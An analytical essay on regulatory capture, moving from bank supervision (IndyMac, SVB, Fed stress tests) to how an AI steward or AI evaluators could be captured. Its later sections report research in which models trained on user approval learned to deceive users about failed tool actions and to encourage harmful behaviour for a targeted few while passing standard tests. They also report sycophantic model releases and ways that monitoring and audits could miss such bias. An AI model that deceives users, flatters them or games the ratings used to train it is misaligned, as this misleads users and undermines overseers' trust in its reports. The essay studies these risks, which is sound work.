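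IndyMac's case shows in more detail how the OTS treated one troubled thrift. A thrift counted as "well capitalized" if its capital was at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Below that level, it needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, the large sums that brokers place with whichever bank pays most. In May 2008 IndyMac's auditors proposed corrections that would have put it below 10 percent for the quarter that had ended on 31 March. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009), IndyMac's chief executive asked the OTS's western regional director, on a 9 May call with the auditors, whether the thrift could count money it received that day as though it had arrived before the quarter ended. The director agreed without asking for documents. IndyMac backdated $18 million, the amount it needed,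 and failed two months later at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

The backdating may have added to the loss, though it did not cause a loss of that size. Without the backdating, the FDIC might have been able to arrange a sale at no cost to the fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac*.

The inspector general found five more thrifts that had backdated capital, and the OTS had not treated them alike:

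- It ordered one thrift to backdate.
- It told another not to, then let the entry stand when the thrift did so anyway.
- It discovered two cases afterwards and left them alone.
- It made the last thrift restate its accounts.

An OTS spokesman told the International Business Times that the cases amounted to "a piece of paper in a file", because each transaction would have been acceptable if the parent company had signed a promissory note in time (*U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*).

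These cases look more like material capture, or plain indulgence, than capture through belief. When the agency's senior deputy director ordered the backdating, regional staff had just told headquarters that the thrift had no such note. At another thrift, an OTS accountant explained to examiners why the accounting rules forbade it. So people inside the agency knew the true position, and their superiors disregarded it. But fee income does not fully explain the leniency. The OTS had recently demanded that the thrift it ordered to backdate hold 15 percent capital, well above the ordinary threshold, and an agency trying to please a fee-paying thrift would be unlikely to do that.

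### Officials who resisted the prevailing view

Some officials warned of danger before 2008, and where they worked provides another test of whether distance from banks protects judgment. Claudio Borio and William White were economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, a bank for central banks that supervises no commercial banks and sets no country's interest rates. In 2003 they told the Jackson Hole symposium that low inflation could hide a dangerous build-up of debt and asset prices, and that central banks should sometimes raise interest rates to restrain it. This contradicted the Fed's view that it could clean up after a bubble.

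Distance from Wall Street may have helped Borio and White think this. It also meant the opinion carried little risk for them, since they would not have had to answer for the resulting unemployment if they had been wrong. They used the same economics as the officials who disagreed with them. Distance and institutional independence clearly did not protect everybody, because the Basel Committee's secretariat was in their building while the Committee was deciding to rely on banks' internal models.

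Brooksley Born had been much closer to the industry, having led the derivatives practice of a large Washington law firm before she became chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1996. In May 1998 the CFTC asked in a published paper whether derivatives traded privately between firms needed more regulation. Greenspan, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt objected the same day. They argued that even asking could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. This was a serious point, because some of the contracts might have been legally void if they counted as futures. Congress soon barred the CFTC from acting for several months, and in 2000 it removed most such contracts from the agency's authority.

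Born's career suggests that knowing an industry well can make an official more alert to its faults, as with the two former bankers who asked the hardest questions about mortgages at the FOMC. She also had an institutional reason to act, because the futures exchanges that the CFTC oversaw competed with derivatives dealers. Still, a fair test would need to include officials who warned of disasters that never came, and there is no list of them.

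### Canada, Australia and Spain

Whole countries make a somewhat better test, because one can compare their rules as well as their officials' opinions.

| | Contact with banks | Earlier failures | What supervisors did | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Close: six banks dominated, and levies on the industry paid for supervision | Two small banks in 1985 | Limited a bank's total assets to about 20 times its capital | A market in short-term securities backed by loans froze in 2007 |
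| Australia | Close: four banks dominated, and levies paid for supervision | The insurer HIH in 2001 | Set stricter capital rules for mortgages than Basel II did | The government had to guarantee banks' borrowing in October 2008 |
| Spain | Very close: inspectors worked permanently inside the largest banks | Dozens of banks around 1980 | Made banks set money aside in good years for later losses | Savings banks collapsed after a property boom |

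None of these supervisors was distant from the banks, so distance cannot explain the better results. Industry fees funded the Canadian and Australian supervisors, as they did the OTS, but Canadian and Australian banks could not take their fees to a rival agency. This suggests that the danger at the OTS came from relying on fees from banks that could choose their supervisor, and that fees alone may do little harm.

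Recent failures seem to have helped in Australia, where the supervisor became more demanding after an official inquiry into HIH criticised it for being too passive. But the United States had created the OTS in response to the failure of more than a thousand thrifts, so a crisis does not reliably make supervisors more cautious.

Market structure and luck also mattered. Canadians with small down payments had to buy mortgage insurance, usually with government backing, and most lenders kept the loans they made. Australia exported iron ore and coal to a booming China. It also barred mergers among its four big banks, which protected their profits at home and gave them less reason to buy American mortgage securities. A supervisor can be firm without meeting much resistance when its banks are comfortably profitable.

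Spain is the most instructive of the three. Its central bank avoided two errors that other supervisors made, by making banks build reserves during the boom and hold capital against the off-balance-sheet companies in which banks elsewhere hid mortgage securities. Foreign officials praised it in 2008. Yet it let the savings banks, many of which had regional politicians on their boards, lend enormous sums to property developers. The central bank's inspectors had the closest contact with the lenders, and in May 2006 their association wrote to the economy minister complaining that the governor was passive about the risks. Their superiors did not act on the warning. Spain borrowed about €41 billion from its European partners in 2012 to rescue the banks.

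### The 2009 stress tests

Reforms can also serve as tests. If supervisors were too optimistic because they relied on the banks' figures, giving them other figures should have made them less optimistic.

In the spring of 2009 the Fed and the other agencies examined the 19 largest American bank holding companies at the same time. Supervisors chose the scenario, a recession deeper than forecasters expected. Each bank estimated its own losses, and supervisors compared the estimates and adjusted those that looked too low. If one bank expects to lose 4 percent on its mortgages and another expects to lose 9 percent on similar ones, a supervisor can ask why without knowing the right figure. An examiner who sees only one bank cannot make this comparison, and the comparison doesn't help when every bank makes the same mistake.

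The agencies concluded that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years, and that ten of them together needed $75 billion more capital. Investors found this credible and supplied much of the money. The scenario was hardly extreme, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009 and the actual figure was higher, at 9.3 percent.

In 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks, relying more on the banks' own calculations than American supervisors had. Only seven failed, and Ireland's two largest banks passed a few months before the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The difference between the American and European results may reflect government funding as well as who did the calculations. The American government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not, so its supervisors could announce bad news safely. Several European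 governments could not have afforded to cover the capital shortfalls that an honest test would have revealed.

The Fed has since made the test annual. It collects standardised data on individual loans from every large bank and projects losses with its own models. Since 2020 the result has helped set each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio falls by three percentage points in the test, the bank must hold roughly three points more than the basic minimum. In a Fed staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress testing framework*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) calculate that the tested firms' common equity has grown by more than $1 trillion since 2009 and that their capital ratios have more than doubled. Better information was only part of the cause, since international minimum standards rose in the same period.

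### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021 and put much of its new money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

That April the Fed published a review by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, which reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had criticised its management of cash and, late in 2022, its modelling of interest-rate risk. When one of the bank's models showed that rising rates would hurt it too much, it changed the model's assumptions to lower the measured risk. Supervisors knew much of this but were slow to force changes, waiting for more evidence and seeking consensus. They had continued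 to rate the bank as sound while it tripled in size.

These habits are much like those Beim and McCurdy described in New York in 2009. They persisted after the reforms, at a different Reserve Bank and with a different kind of bank. Few of the usual conditions for cultural capture applied, since the risk that bonds lose value when rates rise is among the simplest in finance. Barr partly blamed a 2018 law that loosened the rules for banks of this size and a change of policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Staff said the policy change had put pressure on them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. Quarles rejected this account. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that the review was the work of a single board member and called for an independent one.

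Supervisors who build their own models avoid the banks' errors but can still make mistakes. The Fed's own stress test would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, which was not due to take part until 2024, and the severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling interest rates.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

In December 2024 the Fed said it would overhaul the stress tests, citing changes in administrative law, and banking groups sued it the same month for a say in their design. Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025. That October the Fed proposed to publish its full models, including the equations and coefficients, and to invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to a model. It adopted the plan on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.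 The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, which it expects to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. The averaging will start in 2028, according to Bao (2026) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Those swings were a problem. In the 2025 test the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points, a smaller drop than in recent years, and the Federal Reserve (2025) attributed this partly to "unintended volatility in the models". A bank can hardly plan its lending if its capital requirement changes for reasons nobody intended. Bowman complained that banks had no meaningful way to appeal, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. (The American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal, was one of the groups that sued.) A secret model may also contain an error for years. Aiken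 and colleagues add that publishing the models could let academics and analysts find mistakes and help investors judge banks better.

Barr, who had stepped down as vice chair but remained a governor, cast the only vote against both the proposal and the final rule. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) gives ten objections, two of which bear directly on capture.

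One is that banks will move into assets whose losses the model underestimates. Suppose the Fed's model projects that a recession would cause losses of $5 per $100 of warehouse loans and $7 per $100 of office loans, when the true figures are $8 and $7. A bank that has not seen the model and holds $50 billion of each has a projected loss of $6 billion and a true loss of $7.5 billion. A bank that has seen it can put all $100 billion into warehouse loans, which lowers its projected loss to $5 billion but raises its true loss to $8 billion.

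The other is what Barr calls a "one-way ratchet", which is information capture by selection. Suppose the model overstates losses by $1 billion on each of five kinds of loan and understates them by $1 billion on each of five others, so that the total is right. Banks send in good evidence about the overstatements and keep quiet about the understatements. If the Fed corrects only the errors it hears about, its total will be $5 billion too low, even though every correction was accurate.

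Comments from people with opposing interests could stop the ratchet, as Milgrom and Roberts would predict. But few people outside banking have the time or money to check a loss model. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments. Under the proposal, the Fed would also have to consult before any model change that could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points. Aiken and colleagues accept that risks could build up during the delay, and that disclosure could lead banks to copy the Fed's models, which would create a new source of correlated error.

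Barr also doubted that requirements would stay level. He calculated that the revised models for loan, trading and operational losses would make the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised. The staff expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this, but that model relies partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. Barr objected again when the Fed froze requirements until 2027 so that it could consider comments first (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks then lost less capital in the June 2026 test than in any since 2020. Either safer banks or an easier test could explain that result, and Barr had already called the proposed scenario mild by past standards.

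Barr suggested dealing with the complaints instead by separating capital requirements from the test results, as Bloomberg's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) describes. Banks would then have less to gain from gaming the test, and the Fed could keep it unpredictable. Bao reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants to stop using the test to set capital, and would use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

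The Fed also changed everyday supervision in late 2025. It told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork, and it announced plans to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Turner's criticism that the FSA checked procedures while missing unsound businesses supports the new focus. But the Fed also told examiners to rely more on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, which returns some of the checking to the bank.

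The industry acted deliberately and policy moved its way, but Barr and Bowman disagree about whether the public will lose, so it would be hasty to call all this capture. It also doesn't look much like osmosis, because banks made their case in court and in public, and Bowman, a former community banker and state bank commissioner, had held similar views for years.

### The rival explanations that survive

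Ignorance explains some of the supervisors' leniency. States that trained their examiners less were more lenient, and in 2009 supervisors became tougher once they could compare banks. But ignorance does not explain why OTS officials overruled their own accountants, or why supervisors delayed so long at Silicon Valley Bank. It can also be hard to separate from capture, because a supervisor may be ignorant because she relies on a bank for her facts.

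Elected leaders' ideology is a better explanation. They choose the people who run the agencies, and the Fed's approach to supervision changed soon after Bowman took over from Barr, although largely the same examiners were visiting the same banks. If the cause were examiners absorbing bankers' views through contact, the change should have been slower. But the politicians may have got their own views from bankers, as with Britain's ministers before the crisis.

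Legal limits stopped Born outright. They also help explain the stress-test reforms, which the Fed announced while Barr was still in charge of supervision. Since 2024 American courts have deferred less to agencies, so the banks might have won their lawsuit against secret models that set binding requirements. Even an official with no sympathy for the banks might have preferred to publish the models rather than risk a judge ordering it.

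Competition between financial centres gives even a sceptical supervisor a reason to be lenient, because strict rules may send business abroad. This explanation fits London before the crisis, and Britain's decision in January 2025 to delay its version of the Basel rules until it saw what America would do. It would also help to explain why supervisors in Canada and Australia, where banks mostly served customers at home, could be firmer. But it does not explain Spain, where the savings banks also served local customers and could not have moved to London or New York, yet their supervisor let them grow until they failed.

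## How suppliers of information and feedback could capture an AI steward

No government has entrusted its decisions to an AI steward, so there is no record to search for signs of capture. But one can ask which of the ways banks may have influenced supervisors depended on human weakness. Friendship and ambition may have no effect on a machine. Supervisors also had to get their facts from the banks, and this kind of influence could work on an AI steward too, because whoever supplies evidence can mislead anything that learns from it.

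| Route to bank supervisors | Counterpart for an AI steward |
|---|---|
| Banks chose much of what supervisors saw | The people and firms it governs supply its records and reports |
| Supervisors relied on the banks' models | It learns from texts, tools and forecasts that those parties produce |
| Ministers and superiors approved of leniency | Interested groups rate its decisions, or produce the results that count as success |
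| Staff moved between agencies and banks | No direct counterpart; the nearest is a developer with interests of its own that trains each successor |

### Choosing what the steward sees

In the earlier example, a supervisor with time for five loan files learned almost nothing from them because the bank had picked them. An AI steward supervising the bank could read all twenty, or every file the bank has. Flooding it with information would also work less well, because it does not get tired.

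Reading quickly doesn't help a steward with records it never receives. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, point out that most financial data stay inside the firm that produced them. Even when a firm shares data with an authority, the firm may control access and allow the data to be used only for checking compliance. Danielsson and his co-authors add that authorities usually learn which data mattered only after a crisis. A steward could therefore miss the danger even if it received all the data it asked for.

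A bank might also use AI to choose its evidence. If the steward ran on a model that anyone could buy, the bank could test a thousand versions of a report on its own copy and submit the one that produced the most lenient judgment. It could do this without writing anything false. Bankers before 2008 had no way to rehearse a meeting with an examiner that many times.

### Learning from interested parties

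A steward would have picked up beliefs before it received any bank's records, because developers train AI models on text. If they had trained a model on what people wrote about finance in 2005, the text would have included many claims that securitisation had spread risk safely. Some of the writers worked for banks, and others were officials who agreed with them. The banks would have influenced the model without knowing it would ever exist.

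Someone could also capture an AI steward on purpose. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) suggest that firms might feed particular data into other people's training algorithms. But they seem more worried that banks and authorities will all come to depend on the same AI system by accident. The authorities might then notice a weakness only once a crisis had begun. Danielsson and Uthemann think this shared dependence is likely because computing power, data and skilled staff are scarce, which favours a few large vendors. They recommend that authorities use several systems from different vendors, trained on different data.

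Using models trained on different data matters more than using models from different vendors. Suppose a steward uses five models to forecast whether house prices will crash. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and the steward initially considers a crash as likely as not. All five predict no crash. If their errors are independent, the odds against a crash are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If they were all trained on the same lenders' records and make the same errors, the five forecasts provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are only 4 to 1. A steward that wrongly assumed independence would put the chance of a crash at about 0.1 percent when it was 20 percent.

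This is correlated error, as when the IMF trusted national supervisors who had trusted the banks. Buying systems from five companies may not prevent it, because vendors often train on overlapping data, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), which Danielsson co-directs at the London School of Economics.

### Rating the steward's decisions

Developers could train a steward on people's ratings of its decisions. Suppose the public supplies 70 percent of the ratings and on average gives policy A 6 out of 10 and policy B 5. An interested group supplies the other 30 percent and gives A 2 and B 9. The overall average is then 4.8 for A and 6.2 for B, so training would favor B.

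| | Public's rating (70% of ratings) | Group's rating (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Policy B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 |

The average rating is 4.8 for A (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2) and 6.2 for B (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9), so training that rewards higher ratings would favour B, although the public prefers A. Because the group prefers B by seven points and the public prefers A by only one, B has the higher average whenever the group supplies more than an eighth of the ratings.

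Counting votes instead of averaging scores would stop the group from gaining by giving extreme ratings. If everyone outside the group preferred A, A would win by 70 percent to 30. But if only 60 percent of them preferred A, A would get 42 percent of the votes and lose. Weighting the ratings by each group's share of the population would work better. If the interested group makes up 3 percent of the population, A wins again, by about 5.9 to 5.1. But the developer has to know who belongs to the group, which may be hard if the group recruits customers or creates false accounts to submit ratings.

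The raters don't have to be dishonest, since bankers who give a light capital requirement 9 out of 10 may sincerely think that it helps everyone. If the ratings affected only one decision, this would just be a badly run vote. But training on them also changes how the steward judges later policies, including some that the group never rated. Developers often train a second model to predict people's ratings, then use its predictions to score many more decisions than people could. If that model predicts high scores for light rules, the group's preference could affect decisions on subjects that nobody in the group had considered.

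A developer could judge the steward on results instead of relying on raters, but the firms the steward governs often produce those results too. A bank can postpone a loss by lending a struggling borrower the money for the next instalment, and the steward's record will look better in the meantime.

Accurate results can also mislead, because crises are rare. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann cite an estimate that a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Suppose a loose rule doubles the yearly chance to two in 43. A country with the loose rule would have a 62 percent chance of avoiding a crisis for ten years, compared with 79 percent under the strict rule. A decade without a crisis is therefore weak evidence that the loose rule is safe. Banks might also lend more and report higher profits under it every year. A steward trained on yearly results could learn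 to favour the loose rule even if nobody had tampered with anything.

### Who trains the next one

A steward has no former colleagues at a bank and no prospect of a job there, but its developer may still have commercial interests, and might sell AI to the same banks that the steward supervises. The developer would also choose the training data and ratings for each new version. An agency can replace a retiring supervisor with someone who thinks differently, but a developer that trained each steward partly on the last one's decisions could pass the same bias down indefinitely.

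An authority could try to build its own system, but the Systemic Risk Centre puts the cost of a good private one at hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. It suspects that most authorities could not manage this and suggests they work with vendors in their own country. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* recommends that authorities develop internal expertise and systems, but also outsource critical AI functions to vendors. Outsourcing may be the only affordable choice, though it would make authorities more dependent on the vendors. An authority could limit the danger by controlling the training ratings itself and testing each new version before accepting it.

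### An AI central banker

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann have come closest to describing a captured AI steward. In VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, they imagine "BoB", the Bank of England Bot, which gradually takes over the work of a central bank. They expect BoB to be good at everyday supervision, where the rules are known and similar events happen often enough to learn from, but much worse at preventing crises.

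They give several reasons in their 2022 paper. One is that people change their behaviour once an authority acts on it. If BoB finds that a certain kind of loan rarely defaults and starts to favour it, banks will find ways to make riskier loans look like that kind, and the old pattern will no longer hold. Another is that every crisis is different, so records of past crises won't show where the next one will start. BoB would also need precise objectives, and nobody knows how to write down "keep the financial system stable" in enough detail.

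EURISKO, an AI program from the 1980s, illustrates what can go wrong. It won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could move faster. A human admiral would have known without being told that this was unacceptable.

From these problems they derive three dangers:

- **Firms learn to beat it.** BoB has to watch the whole financial system, while an opponent needs only one loophole. By observing BoB's decisions, firms can also work out what it is trying to achieve. BoB could make itself less predictable by acting partly at random, but the public expects supervision to be transparent and fair.
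- **Everyone makes the same move.** BoB and the banks' own systems would settle on similar methods and see the same risks, so the banks would all buy or sell together. Markets would be calmer on most days and more violent on the worst ones.
- **People trust it too much.** BoB would earn trust on simple tasks and then get harder ones. Other safeguards would lapse, until switching it off might endanger the systems that relied on it. They conclude that it "needs a kill switch, but probably will not get one".

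The argument about precise objectives is the most outdated. Danielsson and Uthemann later asked ChatGPT whether admirals may sink their own ships and got a sensible answer, though they note that the model may have learned this famous example in training. Current models can follow general instructions, so BoB would not need a complete formula for financial stability. But it would still have to learn what counts as stable from examples, and interested parties could supply many of those examples.

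The other dangers are more convincing, though the first is not cognitive capture. A bank that finds a loophole gets around BoB without changing its beliefs, whereas a cognitively captured BoB would examine the loophole and judge it sound. The third danger makes cognitive capture harder to correct, because people who have relied on BoB for years may no longer know enough to contradict it. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that limiting AI to an advisory role would prevent this. They argue that once an authority has no other source of advice, the adviser is in effect making the decisions.

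Their later work focuses more on the banks' AI. Supervisors have traditionally tried to control bankers through fines, loss of reputation and the recovery of bonuses. The Systemic Risk Centre observes that these don't deter an algorithm, so the supervisor must rely on bankers to control systems that they may not be able to explain. It proposes that the authority's AI should communicate directly with the banks' AI, for instance to test how it would respond in a crisis. This would be much faster than waiting for quarterly reports. But each bank would have chosen or trained the system that answered, and could train it to sound prudent. Supervisors had a similar problem under Basel II, when they approved the banks' own internal models.

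It also suggests that authorities in several countries could use federated learning to train one shared model without exchanging their underlying data. The model would learn from more banks than any one supervisor can see, which should make it harder for a single bank to mislead. If it learned something false anyway, every country using it would make the same mistake.

### Is an AI steward easier or harder to capture?

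In some ways an AI steward should resist capture better than a person. It does not need a job, and it has no family who mix with lobbyists' families. Kwak's conditions for cultural capture mostly concern similarity, status and social ties, and a machine might be indifferent to all three. This advantage shrinks if developers train the steward to win people's approval, since it may then learn to defer to whoever rates its output.

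A steward could also work from raw records. The New York Fed's examiners relied on bankers partly because they needed help navigating a bank's systems. A steward with direct access to records of every loan and payment would need less help and have less reason to stay on good terms with bankers.

An AI steward's greatest advantage is that people can run it again on altered inputs. The hardest question about supervisors before 2008 was whether they had got their views from the banks, and no one could check what an examiner would have decided in 2005 without her meetings at Citigroup. With a steward, a tester could remove the bank's own forecast from the file and ask for a new decision. If the steward then raised the bank's capital requirement from 5 to 8 percent, the forecast had lowered the requirement by three percentage points. This alone would not prove capture, because a good forecast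 ought to affect the decision, but the tester would know to check the forecast.

The test can also make a captured steward look independent. If the steward learned the banks' view in training, removing the forecast may change nothing because the steward already holds that view. Checking for this would require training another version without the industry's texts and ratings, which would be expensive and might be impossible if no one can tell which texts those are.

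Using many copies of one steward would also make capture harder to detect. Economists detected lenient state examiners in America because federal examiners rated the same banks and disagreed. A thousand copies of one steward would probably give much the same rating, and their agreement would look like confirmation. An agency with a thousand human examiners usually has a few who raise unwelcome concerns, such as those who warned the Atlanta Fed about property in Florida.

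Questioning a captured steward might not help either. It would believe what it said, so questioning would uncover no deception, and it could defend its view with real data and respectable arguments, as many officials could have in 2006. To correct it, people would need information from outside its usual sources, such as randomly selected loan files, reports from borrowers or the judgment of a model with a different training history. They would also need the authority to act when the steward disagreed.

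### Capturing the people who check AI

People would probably have to do some of that checking, and AI companies can influence them in all the ways companies have long influenced people. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They asked experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, how the industry was influencing policy on general-purpose AI.

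| Form of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, including how to measure safety | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Controlling or withholding information | 9 |
| Intellectual or social status | 7 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

The experts were more concerned about how companies framed the problem than about bribes or jobs. This matters for a steward too, because a company that chooses how to measure safety also decides what counts as good feedback. Some interviewees also said that companies fund university laboratories and give academics the computing power they need. That research could become part of a steward's training data, so companies that influence scholars might eventually influence the steward as well.

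Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, and none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak thinks financial regulators identified with finance. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and one of the two most common categories included influence over public narratives. But journalists tend to write about conflict and scandal, so the count is weak evidence of how often influence succeeds. An attempt to influence policy is also not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

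Wei and colleagues also warn that companies could capture the private organisations that test their models, partly because evaluators and company staff attend the same events. These organisations have since begun to work more closely with the companies. On 15 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

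Anthropic compared the six METR staff to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks (Sizov 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA). The METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

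The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring. The New York Fed's own specialists complained that its resident staff were too deferential to bank managers. Spain's resident inspectors, however, warned about the property boom, and their superiors did nothing. Close access may help evaluators learn which documents exist. Not knowing this was a serious gap in METR's earlier work. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR relied on material from Anthropic and had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith.

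The arrangement has several safeguards. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. Bank examiners have more funding and legal power, but they must keep most of their findings secret. Because METR can publish its findings, others can judge whether it has become too lenient.

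However, Anthropic gave this access voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. These ties fit Kwak's account of capture through shared identity and relationships. Unlike a bank examiner, whom the bank cannot remove, an evaluator who depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid displeasing it, even if nobody threatens to withdraw that permission.

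Money may also become a problem. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture's business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry's success that METR lacks.

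On 5 November 2026, METR published its first high-access assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, much more than the narrow categories it had described in October. It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for the public as well as for Anthropic, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

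The evaluators accepted only part of the company's view. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Bank examiners before 2008 seldom contradicted a bank in public, if only because they were not allowed to.

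One disagreement so early cannot show how the evaluators will think after years in Anthropic's offices. METR could test for gradual capture by asking colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic to judge the same evidence, then comparing their conclusions with the embedded team's. Anthropic would have to let those colleagues see what it had redacted.

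## Experiments and incidents with AI systems that depend on interested sources

Developers already train AI systems on users' ratings, let them search websites that anyone can publish, and have them grade and build on one another's work. When these sources are biased, the systems often become biased too.

### Learning from approval

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update had made the model more sycophantic, so it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear rather than what was accurate. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

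OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer explanation. Late in training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The users' ratings probably pulled the model towards their wishes in much the same way as the interested group's did in the earlier ratings example, although nobody had organised the users.

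OpenAI's standard tests before the release looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model anyway because users in a small trial had liked it. That trial was unlikely to expose the fault, since it measured the same kind of approval that had helped cause the fault. OpenAI has since promised to let misgivings like the testers' block a release even when user trials go well.

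The company called its account an early assessment, so the ratings may have mattered less than the other changes. It noticed the problem within days, probably because flattery is easy to spot. People would find it much harder to notice that a steward had become slightly too lenient about capital requirements.

Experiments can isolate the effect of approval better. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) further trained a small, already safety-trained model on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to steal or abuse drugs, and the model learned to provide it.

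Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the simulated users open to this kind of influence. The model still learned to encourage those users, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before the training. An inspector who sampled a steward's decisions could miss a similar pattern. If the steward favoured one of the 50 banks it supervised, a random sample of 20 banks would miss that bank 60 percent of the time.

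The researchers also had models write out their reasoning before they answered, and in it the models almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. This resembles Kwak's lenient examiner, who comes to believe that free markets help ordinary people. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so it is poor evidence of a sincere belief.

No real people took part in these experiments, and the training mostly rewarded approval, whereas OpenAI had combined several signals. The results therefore show what strong pressure from ratings can do, but not how often such effects occur in ordinary products.

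### How sycophantic are current models?

Sycophancy remains common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

Sycophancy does not seem to be getting steadily worse or better. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

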